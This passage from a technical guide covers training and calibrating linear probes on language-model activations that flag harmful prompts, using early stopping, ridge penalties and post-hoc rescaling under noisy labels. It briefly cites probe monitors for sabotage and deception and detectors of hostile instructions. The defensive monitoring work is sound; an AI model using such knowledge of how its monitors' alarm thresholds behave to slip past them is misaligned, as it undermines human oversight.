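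Even when both criteria favour stopping, they can favour different times. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the log loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after the best possible recalibration of the scores. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minima at different times, and the validation loss was lowest at a point that minimised neither. The paper recommends choosing the stopping time by refinement error alone. After each pass, the developer finds the multiplier for the logits that gives the lowest validation loss and records that loss. Training stops where the recorded loss is lowest, and the scores are then rescaled to correct their calibration. Refinement error depends on the whole score, so it can detect changes that leave every example on the same side of 0.5.

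Some early stopping rules need no validation set. *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) computes a stopping time from a bound on the test loss. The bound uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels. In one test with small neural networks on handwritten digits, the bound was 0.2138 at the chosen time and 0.2274 at the end of training. This improvement is small, and the rule's value for linear probes is unknown.

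### When the validation labels are noisy too

Validation labels usually come from the same source as the training labels and contain the same kinds of error. Let m be the logit of a validation example, with its sign chosen so that it is positive if the probe predicts the true class. With a flip rate of η, the expected loss on the recorded label is

(1 − η) log(1 + e^(−m)) + η log(1 + e^m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) + ηm.

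The right-hand side is the loss on the clean label plus ηm, so a noisy validation set penalizes confidence in correct predictions. At η = 0.1, raising every correct logit by 1 adds 0.1 to the validation loss, on top of any change in the clean loss.

To see how this affects the stopping time, take the version of the example in which new prompts have random values on the private coordinates, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The criteria then behave approximately as follows:

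| t | Error, clean labels | Error, noisy labels | Log loss, clean labels | Log loss, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2% | 12% | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 5% | 14% | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 7% | 16% | 0.31 | 1.55 |

A developer who minimises the noisy loss would stop by about t = 1, with typical scores near 0.9 for prompts that are all harmful. These scores are calibrated to the recorded label but too low for the clean one. Someone who read them as probabilities of harm and set an alarm threshold of 0.95 would miss almost every harmful prompt. With clean validation labels, the loss reaches its minimum later, around t = 10. But the clean loss changes so little between t = 1 and t = 100 that a small validation set could easily give the wrong stopping time.

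Noisy labels distort the validation error much less. Buna and colleagues note that if all labels flip with the same probability η, the expected error on noisy labels is η + (1 − 2η) times the error on clean labels. The two errors therefore rank stopping times in the same order, although the differences are smaller on noisy labels and take more examples to detect. In the table, clean error rises from 0% to 2%, while noisy error rises by only about 1.5 percentage points.

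The ranking can change if the flip rates differ between classes. Suppose again that annotators miss a fifth of harmful prompts and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. Missing a harmful prompt raises the probe's expected number of noisy errors by 0.6, because the recorded label disagrees with a correct answer 20% of the time and with a wrong one 80% of the time. A false alarm raises it by 0.96. Choosing the stopping time by noisy error would therefore favour probes that miss harmful prompts over probes that raise false alarms.

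If a mislabelled training prompt has a near-copy in the validation set with the same wrong label, memorising that label lowers the validation loss, and the developer will train for too long. Keeping all variants of a prompt in the same set avoids this.

### Step size, scaling and solvers

A number of training steps is only meaningful together with the step size and whether the loss is summed or averaged. In the 100-prompt example, reaching t = 1 takes 100 steps of size 0.01 or 20 steps of size 0.05. Both counts are 100 times larger if the code averages the loss instead of summing it. Wu and colleagues therefore plot their simulation against the product of step size and number of steps. Training speed also depends on the scale of the activations, so a stopping time tuned on one layer or model may be far off on another.

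A developer who checks the validation loss only at long, equal intervals can also easily miss the useful window. In the example, the window spans a factor of ten in time but ends at t = 3, after which each step changes very little. Checking after 1, 2, 4, 8, ... steps would find the window with few evaluations.

Standardising the activations can remove the early phase. In the 100-prompt example with balanced classes, it scales up the private coordinates so much that the probe no longer learns the signal first, and the scores of mislabelled prompts move towards their wrong labels from the first step. The effect should be weaker with real activations, but standardising still scales up dimensions that vary little, and early stopping works by leaving those dimensions almost unused.

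Adam has a similar effect. Its first step changes every weight by the same amount, however large the gradient, so in the example the signal weight and the private weights initially change at the same rate. A stopping rule developed for gradient descent doesn't apply to Adam with the same number of steps.

Early stopping does not help with Newton's method when the activations are linearly independent, because the first step already fits all the wrong labels. Starting from zero weights, the smallest Newton step gives every training example a signed logit of exactly 2. Scikit-learn's default solver, L-BFGS, begins with a step along the gradient, so its first iterates may still be useful. But its step lengths vary, so a limit of 20 iterations, for example, does not correspond to a particular training time. A ridge penalty is more dependable with such solvers, and its strength plays much the same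 role as 1/t.

### A stopping rule from a recent probe paper

*Telling FIBS* trains its linear probes with AdamW for up to six passes through 152,980 rows. It stops training when the validation loss has not improved for one pass, and keeps the weights with the lowest validation loss. The training loss has no ridge term, and the selected settings use no other weight penalty. In the search for these settings, the 5,000 validation rows share no source prompt with the training rows. The six probes, each on a different layer, stop together based on their average loss, so training may stop too early for some layers and too late for others.

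In that search, stopping too early was the greater risk. After a single pass, the validation loss of the linear probes depended heavily on the learning rate (Adam's step size):

| Learning rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.620 |
| 0.0005 | 0.499 |
| 0.001 | 0.442 |
| 0.005 | 0.339 |

A constant score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, so the probe with the lowest learning rate had learned little and was probably underconfident. In 43 of 48 runs with linear probes and small neural networks, the loss was lowest at the last check of the pass. If label errors were random flips, the estimated label error rate of 0.74% would allow a loss as low as about 0.044. The best linear setting had a loss of 0.339, so wrong labels were not the main limit.

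This dataset is a mild test of early stopping. With 4,096 dimensions, d/n is about 0.027, well below the separability boundary of 0.149 for Gaussian activations and a flip rate of 1%. The linear probes probably could not have fitted every label, so their weights would probably have stayed finite without a stopping rule. A set of 3,000 prompts with the same activations would be separable, and the stopping time would determine how extreme the scores become.

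## Ridge penalties

With a ridge penalty, the weights of a probe stay finite however long training runs. The probe minimises

J(w) = L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where L is the mean logistic loss on the training set. Once the probe fits every training label, larger weights can lower L only slightly, but they keep raising the penalty. If the solver reaches the minimum, the scores depend on λ and not on the number of training steps.

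### A unique minimum and a bound on the norm

We leave out the intercept for now. For any λ above zero, J goes to infinity as the weights grow, so it has a minimum. If two different weight vectors both reached that minimum, L at their midpoint would be at most the average of its values at the two vectors, because L is convex, and the squared norm would be strictly below its average. J would then be below its minimum at the midpoint, which is impossible. The solution is therefore unique, whether or not the data are separable.

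Comparing this solution with w = 0 gives a bound on its norm. At w = 0 every score is 0.5 and J is log 2. J is no higher at the minimum, and L is never negative, so (λ/2)‖w‖² is at most log 2 and

‖w‖ ≤ √(2 log 2/λ).

In scikit-learn, λ is 1/(Cn), so the bound on the weight norm is about 1.18√(Cn). With the default C = 1, the bound is 37 for 1,000 training examples and would be 66 for the 3,175 examples used by Kramár and colleagues. A weight norm of 37 allows an activation of length 1 to have a logit of 37, which gives a score that rounds to exactly 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. This bound alone rules out a score of 0.9999 only if λ is above 0.016, which means a C below about 0.06 for 1,000 examples.

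The actual norm is usually far below the bound, but it can still be much too large. For example, with 1,000 training examples, 4,096 independent Gaussian dimensions of variance 1, and labels assigned by coin flips, the weight norm at C = 1 is about 3.5. Because the labels are random, the correct score for every new example is 0.5. But the logits of new examples also have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so about half of the scores are below 0.1 or above 0.9, and almost a fifth are below 0.01 or above 0.99.

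In the 100-prompt example the default does much better. Solving for the minimum at different values of C gives:

| C | λ | Score of a new harmful prompt | Signed logit, wrong labels | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.77 | −1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.88 | −1.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.7 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 2.6 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.9992 | 6.6 | 47 |

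At C = 1 the probe still disagrees with the ten wrong labels, and its score is close to the calibrated 0.90. It reaches 0.90 between C = 2 and C = 3, and at C = 10 it fits every label. The default of C = 1 works here because the signal is strong and each prompt's private coordinate is small enough for the penalty to matter. In the coin-flip example, each activation has a length of about 64, so small weights can memorise a label.

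### Standardising changes the penalty

A value of λ can be interpreted only if the scale of the activations is known. If every activation is multiplied by c, weights c times smaller give the same logits with a penalty c² times smaller. This is equivalent to dividing λ by c², so making the activations ten times larger makes the penalty a hundred times weaker.

Standardising rescales each dimension by a different amount. If dimension j has standard deviation sⱼ, its weight after standardising is sⱼ times the original one, so the penalty in terms of the original weights is

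(λ/2) Σ sⱼ²wⱼ².

Standardising weakens the ridge penalty on weights for low-variance dimensions and strengthens it for high-variance ones. This is a problem if the labels depend mostly on the high-variance dimensions, because the penalty is then most useful on the low-variance ones.

The 100-prompt example is an extreme case. With balanced classes, standardising leaves the signal unchanged but stretches each private coordinate about tenfold. At C = 1 the probe then fits all ten wrong labels, and their signed logit rises from −1.2 to about 3.0. A new harmful prompt with only the signal scores 0.82. If new prompts also have random values on the private coordinates, with a standard deviation of 0.1 before standardising, the probe misclassifies about 27% of them, while the unstandardised probe misclassifies almost none. A stronger penalty helps little because it also shrinks the signal weight,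 and the error rate is still 21% in the limit of very large λ.

The damage should be much smaller with real activations, but a developer who switches standardising on or off has to choose λ again.

### The intercept

Scikit-learn's default solver leaves the intercept b out of the penalty, so at the minimum of J the mean training score equals the share of positive labels. A very strong penalty therefore pushes every score towards that share. If the penalty also applied to the intercept, it would push the scores towards 0.5, which is badly wrong when, say, 2% of prompts are harmful.

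The solution is still unique and finite if the training set contains both labels. If all labels were positive, b would grow without limit. The norm bound now comes from a comparison with w = 0 and the best intercept, which lowers the bound when the classes differ in size. With 10% positives, C = 1 and 1,000 examples, the bound falls from 37 to about 25.

A free intercept absorbs any constant shift of the activations, so subtracting the mean does not change the fitted scores. Only dividing by the standard deviation changes the penalty.

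### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Without a penalty, Σ(yᵢ − sᵢ)zᵢ is zero at the minimum, if there is one. A ridge penalty changes this condition to

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)zᵢ = λ‖w‖².

The right-hand side is positive, so larger logits would fit the training labels better. The penalty shrinks the logits, which counteracts the overconfidence of an unpenalised fit. If λ is too small, some of the overconfidence remains, and if it is too large, the scores are too close to 0.5.

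Clarté and colleagues calculate this change in their Gaussian model, in which τ measures the label noise. The calibration error at a score above 0.5 goes from positive to negative as λ grows. When λ is very large, an activation must be so far from the hyperplane to score 0.75 that its label is almost certainly positive, so the error approaches −0.25. In their plot for five training examples per dimension, nearly the same value of λ removes the error at scores of 0.6 and 0.9.

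However, a single λ cannot correct every score exactly. With τ = 0.5, even with unlimited data, an unpenalised probe remains overconfident for scores between 0.5 and 0.937 and underconfident above 0.937, because the sigmoid differs slightly in shape from the curve that generates the labels. Random label flips cause a larger mismatch of this kind.

### Choosing λ by loss or by error

Developers usually train the probe with several values of λ and keep the one that does best on a validation set. Unlike log loss, validation error doesn't depend on the size of the logits, so selecting λ by validation error only improves the probe's direction.

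In most settings that Clarté and colleagues examined, choosing λ by validation loss made the probe much less overconfident at a score of 0.75 than choosing it by validation error. The ranking reversed when there were many examples per dimension and the labels were noisy. With few examples per dimension, choosing by loss made the probe mildly underconfident. The choice had almost no effect on accuracy. At τ = 0.5, the test error rates differed by only about 0.0001. A developer who looks only at accuracy could therefore pick the worse-calibrated probe without noticing.

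Better average calibration can come with a wider spread of true probabilities among examples with the same score. Suppose a probe gives 0.75 to a thousand prompts, half of which are harmful with probability 0.95 and half with probability 0.55. The score is calibrated on average, but it is off by 0.2 for every prompt. Clarté and colleagues measured this spread using the Bayes-optimal classifier's probabilities. Among examples that the probe scored 0.75, these probabilities varied more when λ was chosen to minimise the loss than when it was chosen to minimise the error.

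Knowing the size of the true weights is not enough to set λ well. In a variant with labels from a logistic model, Clarté and colleagues drew the true weights from a known Gaussian distribution and set the penalty to match it, so that the fitted weights were the most probable ones given the data. The probe was overconfident and had a higher ECE than with either of the penalties chosen by validation, both of which were stronger. Using only the most probable weights ignores the uncertainty about them, and accounting for it would pull the scores towards 0.5.

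The matching penalty in that variant corresponds to C = 1 in scikit-learn when activations have an average length of about 1. With 4,096 standardised dimensions, the length is 64, and the same penalty corresponds to C = 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. Scikit-learn's default of C = 1 would be thousands of times too weak for this problem.

### How close ridge and early stopping are

In the 100-prompt example, the ridge solutions resemble the probes that gradient flow passes through. For the summed loss used there, C corresponds to the training time t. The probe stopped at t = 1 scores a new harmful prompt 0.90, and the ridge probe at C = 1 scores it 0.88. At t = C = 100, the scores are 0.994 and 0.98. For every value of C from 1 to 10,000 in the table above, the stopped probe's weight vector is between 1.1 and 1.4 times as long as the ridge probe's, and their directions agree to within a few degrees.

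Wu and colleagues prove a much looser version of this for every smooth convex loss. Run gradient descent from zero with a small enough step size, and set

λ = 1/(step size × number of steps).

The norm of the stopped weights is then between 0.585 and 3.415 times the norm of the ridge weights, and the angle between the two weight vectors is at most 45 degrees.

The proof is short. Let w be the stopped weights and u the ridge weights. A standard inequality for gradient descent gives

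L(w) + (λ/2)‖w − u‖² ≤ L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖².

The right-hand side is the ridge objective at its minimum. Because of the curvature that the penalty adds, the objective at w is higher than this by at least (λ/2)‖w − u‖². Combining the two inequalities gives

‖w − u‖² ≤ ‖w‖²/2.

u lies in a ball centered at w with a radius of 0.71 times the length of w. The ball's nearest and farthest points from the origin give the two factors, and a line from the origin tangent to the ball makes a 45-degree angle with w.

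These limits are too wide to show that one method is calibrated whenever the other is. For example, multiplying a logit of 2.20 by 3.415 gives 7.5, which raises the score from 0.90 to 0.9994. Wu and colleagues note that their guarantees for a well-chosen stopping time can easily be adapted to ridge penalties, so a well-chosen λ should also give calibrated scores under their assumptions. However, that λ depends on the unknown true weights, as the stopping time does.

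On separable data, both methods approach the maximum-margin direction as training gets longer or λ gets smaller, so the angle between their weight vectors goes to zero. The distance between the vectors is harder to determine because both grow without limit. Wu and colleagues show that, for a suitable choice of λ at each training time, this distance also goes to zero if the support vectors with positive coefficients in the maximum-margin solution span the same space as all the training activations. This condition holds whenever every example is such a support vector, as in the 100-prompt example, which is common in high dimensions.

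The λ that makes the ridge solution match gradient flow is smaller than the one in the first theorem. With a single example at x = 1, gradient flow reaches a weight of 9.21 at t = 10,000, while the ridge solution for λ = 0.0001 is 7.23. For the ridge solution to reach 9.21, λ must be about 0.000011.

Wu and colleagues also give two training points for which no choice of λ works. Both points have positive labels, and their activations are

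x₁ = (γ, 0) and x₂ = (γ, γ₂), with 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1.

The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), and only x₁ is a support vector, so the support vectors don't span the second dimension. The second weight still grows under both gradient descent and ridge, since it raises the logit of x₂. Under gradient descent it grows roughly like (1/γ₂) log‖w‖. The ridge penalty keeps it smaller by an amount of order log log‖w‖. This gap goes to infinity, but very slowly. At a weight norm of a million, log log‖w‖ is only 2.6, so the example matters little in practice for probes.

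In practice, ridge has the advantage that every optimiser reaches the same weights if it runs to convergence.

### When the validation labels are noisy

Random flips in the validation set favour a larger λ, for the same reason that they favour stopping earlier. In the version of the 100-prompt example where new prompts have random private values, the unstandardised probe gives approximately:

| C | Error, clean labels | Log loss, clean labels | Log loss, noisy labels |
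|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 6% | 0.17 | 0.88 |

With noisy labels, a developer who minimises log loss would choose a C near 1, and a typical harmful prompt would score about 0.88. With clean labels, log loss is lowest near C = 30, where a typical harmful prompt scores 0.97.

Validation error does not favour moderate scores in this way, at least if labels are flipped equally often in both classes. But here it is the same for C = 0.1 and C = 1, which give scores of 0.77 and 0.88 respectively, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

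Some label noise doesn't harm the choice of λ. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* trains probes to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over many attempts. The correctness of one sampled answer is a noisy label for this frequency. The paper proves that the expected Brier score against single answers equals the squared error against the true frequency plus the variance of the answers' correctness. That variance doesn't depend on the probe's scores, so on average the same λ scores best against single answers as against exact frequencies, though finding it takes more single answers.

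Flipped labels behave differently because they are biased. The expected Brier score against them is (s − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is again the probability of a positive recorded label, so it is lowest at s = q. More validation data only makes it more likely that the chosen penalty gives scores that match q instead of p.

A developer who knows the label-flip rate η can remove the bias from the validation loss. The corrected loss for each validation example is (1 − η)/(1 − 2η) times the loss for the recorded label, minus η/(1 − 2η) times the loss for the opposite label. Its expected value is the loss on the clean label. At η = 0.1 the weights are 1.125 and 0.125. The correction makes the estimate noisier, and a wrong η leaves some of the bias in place. Carefully relabelling a few hundred validation examples may be simpler.

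### The Jeffreys-prior penalty

Statisticians often use a different penalty for separable data, which David Firth proposed in 1993. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2024), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, study how it behaves when the number of dimensions is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples. The method maximises

log-likelihood + ½ log det(XᵀWX),

where X includes the column of ones for the intercept and W is a diagonal matrix with the entries sᵢ(1 − sᵢ). If all the scores approach 0 or 1, these entries go to zero and the second term goes to minus infinity, so the fit avoids such weights.

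A one-weight example makes the effect concrete. With n positive examples at x = 1 and no intercept, the penalised score is

s = (n + ½)/(n + 1).

This is 0.75 for one example and 0.955 for ten, as if we had added half a positive and half a negative example to the data. The penalty has no λ to tune, so noisy validation labels cannot distort it. Rescaling the dimensions changes the penalty only by a constant, so standardising them does not change the fitted probabilities.

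The weights are always finite if the columns of X are linearly independent. This condition fails when a probe has more dimensions than examples. The determinant is then zero whatever the weights, so a developer would first have to reduce the activations to fewer directions. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz report average computation times of under two minutes for 2,000 examples and up to 1,100 dimensions.

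In their simulations with Gaussian features, the fitted weights had almost exactly the right average size when the unpenalised solution was finite. When the classes were linearly separable, the penalty shrank the weights too much. Their fitted formula implies that with balanced classes, half as many dimensions as examples and true logits with a standard deviation of 5, the weights are on average about 41% of their true size. They conjecture that dividing the weights by this factor corrects the shrinkage, and simulations support this. The scores can still be miscalibrated after this correction, because random error in each weight adds noise to the logits. The penalty also doesn't correct for flipped labels, which are fitted as if they were real observations.

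### Penalties in published probe work

Papers on probes differ widely in how they limit the weights. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained probes to predict how often a language model answers a question correctly.

| Work | What the probe predicts | Limit on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Cyber-attack requests | No explicit ridge term in the loss; 1,000 full-batch steps of AdamW |
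| *Telling FIBS* | Sabotage and deception | No weight penalty; early stopping on validation loss |
| *On Calibration of Large Language Models* | Share of correct answers | Weight decay of 0.01, chosen from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 on validation data; 100 passes |
| Miao and Ungar | Share of correct answers | Ridge penalty in a least-squares fit; λ chosen from a broad range by validation performance |

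Weight decay is related to a ridge penalty but can be much weaker. At every step, AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 minus the product of the step size and the weight decay, separately from the gradient update. With a step size of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, a thousand steps remove only about 1% of a weight. In that case, the number of steps limits the weight norm far more than the decay does.

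Kramár and colleagues saw at most mild overfitting on their validation sets despite training for 1,000 steps. But they chose alarm thresholds by a weighted error rate, which can stay flat while the scores become overconfident.

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, a weight decay of 0.01 worked best for all three language models. Only gpt-oss-20b's activations were standardised, so the same decay doesn't mean an equally strong penalty for each model. The decay must have been weak on the smallest dataset, GPQA, a set of hard science questions. With 348 training questions in batches of 32, a hundred passes take 1,100 steps. At the largest step size chosen for this dataset, 0.005, AdamW-style decay would shrink a weight by about 5% over the whole run.

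The probes' ECEs were between 0.008 and 0.056 on the five tasks with the most training questions. They were between 0.053 and 0.146 on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition that provided 918 training questions. The higher ECEs may be due to overfitting. They may also be due to the small test sets, 198 questions for GPQA and 90 for AIME, because random variation in a small sample raises the measured ECE.

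Miao and Ungar calibrated the probe in a separate step rather than relying on the ridge penalty. After choosing λ, they fitted an increasing function from the probe's outputs to the observed frequencies on held-out data and used the function's values as the probabilities.

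## Rescaling the scores after training

Miao and Ungar's separate calibration step works for any probe, however it was trained. The developer leaves the weights unchanged, runs the probe on a calibration set of labelled cases that weren't used in training, and fits a function that turns the probe's logits into better probabilities.

### What the common methods fit

Temperature scaling divides every logit z by one number, the temperature T, so the new score is σ(z/T). A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. The developer picks the T with the lowest log loss on the calibration set. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found this method surprisingly effective on most of their image and document datasets. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a 1958 test of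 calibration by the statistician David Cox. In that test, a best T above 1 means the probabilities vary too much.

Platt scaling has two parameters. It fits a small logistic regression with the logit as its only input, so the new score is σ(az + b). Here a does the work of 1/T, and b moves all logits up or down together. (Software needs some care with the fit. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, give an algorithm that avoids numerical difficulties.)

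Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher logit should never get a lower probability. Among all step functions that obey this rule, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. Suppose six calibration cases have logits −6, −2, 1, 3, 7 and 12, and all are harmful except those at −6 and 1. The labels at −2 and 1 are in the wrong order, so the method merges those two cases and gives both 0.5. The others keep their labels as scores, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1. With so few cases, the method can make scores more extreme, as it does at a logit of 3, where the raw score was 0.95. It can add steps as the data grow, so it can correct shapes that a sigmoid can't match, but it can also fit chance patterns in the calibration set.

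When isotonic regression merges scores, it creates ties. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) recalibrates the confidence that language models state in words. Isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, while Platt scaling kept them all. A developer can't later place an alarm threshold between two cases that have the same score.

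In the same work, temperature scaling alone wasn't enough for the small model Gemma3-1B on ARC, a set of science questions. It lowered the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. These figures would fit a model with about 93% confidence and about 24% accuracy. Temperature scaling can lower 0.93 no further than 0.5, which leaves a gap of 0.26, but the b in Platt scaling can lower it to 0.24.

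All three methods should start from the logits, because rounding may have turned some of the scores into exactly 0 or 1.

### Shorter weights in the same direction

Dividing a probe's logit by T gives

z/T = (w/T)·x + b/T,

where b is now the probe's own intercept. This is the logit of a probe with weights w/T and intercept b/T. Temperature scaling therefore shrinks the weight norm by a factor of T and leaves the hyperplane where it was. If growth of the norm was the only problem, the right temperature undoes it completely. In the 100-prompt example, a probe trained to t = 1,000,000 gives new harmful prompts a logit of 12.4, and their recorded labels agree with it 90% of the time. A temperature of 5.6 lowers the logit to 2.20 and the score to 0.90.

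Memorised labels also tilt the weights, and no temperature corrects that. Take the version of the example where new prompts have random values on the private coordinates. Fitting T to a large calibration set with the same 10% flip rate gives approximately:

| Probe | T | Error, clean labels | Log loss, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at t = 1 | 1 (unscaled) | 0% | 0.33 |
| Trained to t = 1,000,000 | 1 (unscaled) | 7% | 1.55 |
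| Trained to t = 1,000,000 | 7.5 | 7% | 0.43 |

Rescaling the scores removes most of the excess loss, but the probe still misclassifies 7% of prompts. The probe whose training was stopped early performs better even without rescaling.

With clean calibration labels, the best temperature is about 3.0, and in this example it makes the scores exactly calibrated to the clean label. The share of harmful prompts that score below 0.01 drops from 2.4% to about 0.1%, so the mistakes are much less confident. Rescaling doesn't correct them, though, and the clean log loss only falls from 0.31 to 0.18. Early stopping or a ridge penalty is still useful even if a developer plans to rescale, because either can keep the direction from tilting.

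### Why the calibration set must be held out

At t = 10,000, the probe in the 100-prompt example fits all its training labels, including the ten wrong ones. If a developer fits the temperature T to the same prompts, reducing T always raises every signed logit and lowers the loss. The fitted temperature therefore goes to zero, which pushes every score to 0 or 1.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero if the classifier gets every calibration case right, and that there is a single best T if it gets at least one wrong. A probe that fits its training labels exactly gets every case in its own training set right, so rescaling on that set makes its overconfidence worse. On new cases, the probe's mistakes and the wrong labels it hasn't memorised keep the best temperature above zero.

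Guo and colleagues note that the held-out set can be the same one used to tune the training. If labels are scarce, a developer can also train the probe five times, each time on four fifths of the data, and collect logits on the remaining fifth.

Fitting one or two parameters takes little data. In the simple version of the example, 100 held-out cases determine the calibrated score of 0.90 to within about 0.03 (one standard error). But the probe may happen to make no mistakes on a small calibration set. A probe with an error rate of 1% has a 37% chance of classifying all of 100 cleanly labelled cases correctly, in which case the best temperature is zero again. Mattei and Loureiro mention two simple remedies: forbidding temperatures below 1, so that rescaling can't make the probe more confident than it was, or smoothing the labels slightly.

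Platt's original method already smooths them. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative calibration cases, it replaces the labels 1 and 0 by

(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2).

With 50 cases of each class, the targets are 0.981 and 0.019. Raising a positive case's predicted probability above 0.981 now increases its loss, so a and b stay finite even if the probe makes no mistakes. The upper target approaches 1 as the number of cases grows, from 0.917 with 10 cases of each class to 0.999 with 1,000.

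Even with these targets, scores can still be too high if Platt scaling is fitted to the training set. Suppose the 100 training prompts have 50 recorded labels of each kind, and a developer applies Platt scaling to them at t = 10,000. The fit pulls their scores to about 0.98. A new harmful prompt then scores 0.96, which is closer than the raw 0.9998 to the 0.90 that matches the recorded labels, but still too high. The targets depend only on the number of prompts with each label, and the training scores contain no information about how often the probe disagrees with new labels.

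### Measured results

Mishra and colleagues recalibrated their medical probes with about 100 statements and tested them on about 100 others. Averaged over four language models, the ECEs were:

| Style of the text | Raw | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
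| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

They describe their Platt scaling as having one parameter instead of the usual two. They attribute the weaker results of isotonic regression to overfitting on so few statements. After Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE below 0.05, though chance alone could account for much of the remaining calibration error. On the question about p-values, the scores were less extreme than before, but the wrong answer still scored higher (0.795) than the right one (0.249).

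We know of few other measurements of calibration before and after rescaling for linear probes on activations, so the remaining evidence comes from related classifiers. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates uncertainty for black-box language models, whose activations are unavailable. Platt scaling with about 100 labels cut its pooled ECE from 0.271 to 0.050. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests fine-tuned detectors of hostile instructions. One detector, based on DeBERTa-v3, was already well calibrated, and temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.02 lowered its ECE from 0.0114 to 0.0052. Its false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 stayed the same because temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5.

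*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studies activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. When a calibration set was available, the rescaled probability of an oracle's answer was about as well calibrated as the agreement among twenty sampled answers, and it required generating only one answer. *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration* (Abbas, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also rescales a language model's output probabilities and, despite its title, uses no probe on activations. The method typically needs 10 to 100 labelled samples. With GPT-J, it lowered the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 on DBPedia, a 14-way topic task, but only from 0.059 to 0.046 on a sentiment task where there was little to correct.

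Comparisons can mislead if only some of the methods are rescaled. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* applies isotonic regression to a model's own estimate of whether it can answer a question, but not to the linear probes. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rescaling reduced the Brier score of the model's estimate from 0.342 to 0.124, lower than the unscaled probe's 0.157. On AIME competition problems, the probe still had the lower score, 0.058 against 0.090. The isotonic regression was fitted on the probes' training questions. That is fair for the model's estimate, which had never been fitted to those labels, but rescaling the probes would have required separate data.

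### Wrong labels in the calibration set

If the calibration labels are noisy, every one of these methods aims at q, the probability of a positive recorded label. With the same known flip rate η for all cases, the earlier correction, which recovers the clean probability p, becomes

p = (q − η)/(1 − 2η).

For q = 0.85 and η = 0.1, this is 0.75/0.8, or about 0.94. The answer depends on η as follows:

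| Assumed η | Clean probability | Harmless cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.889 | 111 |
| 8% | 0.917 | 83 |
| 10% | 0.938 | 63 |
| 12% | 0.961 | 39 |
| 15% | 1.000 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.083 | impossible |

A small error in η changes p by (2q − 1)/(1 − 2η)² times that error, or 1.09 times here. Even so, raising the assumed rate from 8% to 12% halves the expected number of false alarms. An error in η has no effect at q = 0.5 and the most effect at the high scores that set off alarms. Rescaling also multiplies any error in q by 1/(1 − 2η), or 1.25 here.

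Platt scaling can return a q above 1 − η for extreme logits, which makes p exceed 1. A developer can avoid this by including the noise in the model. The developer models the probability that a recorded label is positive as η + (1 − 2η)σ(az + b) and fits a and b to the noisy labels. The clean probability is then σ(az + b). In the example with random private values and a large calibration set, this gives a temperature of 3.0, as clean labels would, instead of 7.5.

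Both corrections rely on the flips being uniform. With the annotators who miss a fifth of harmful prompts and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, a q of 0.70 means a clean probability of 0.87. Assuming a uniform rate of 11%, the average of the two, would give 0.76. If annotators mostly err on borderline prompts, the formula overcorrects the scores of clear ones.

With a few hundred carefully checked labels, the developer can fit Platt scaling to them directly and doesn't need these assumptions. The developer could instead use the checked labels to estimate η, but with 200 labels and a true rate of 10%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, as large as the difference between neighbouring rows around the middle of the table. The developer can check more high-scoring prompts than low-scoring ones, since this doesn't change the share of harmful prompts at any given score. Choosing prompts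 by their recorded label would distort that share. For instance, checking only the prompts labelled "harmless" would make harmful prompts look rarer than they are.

### When harmful cases are rare

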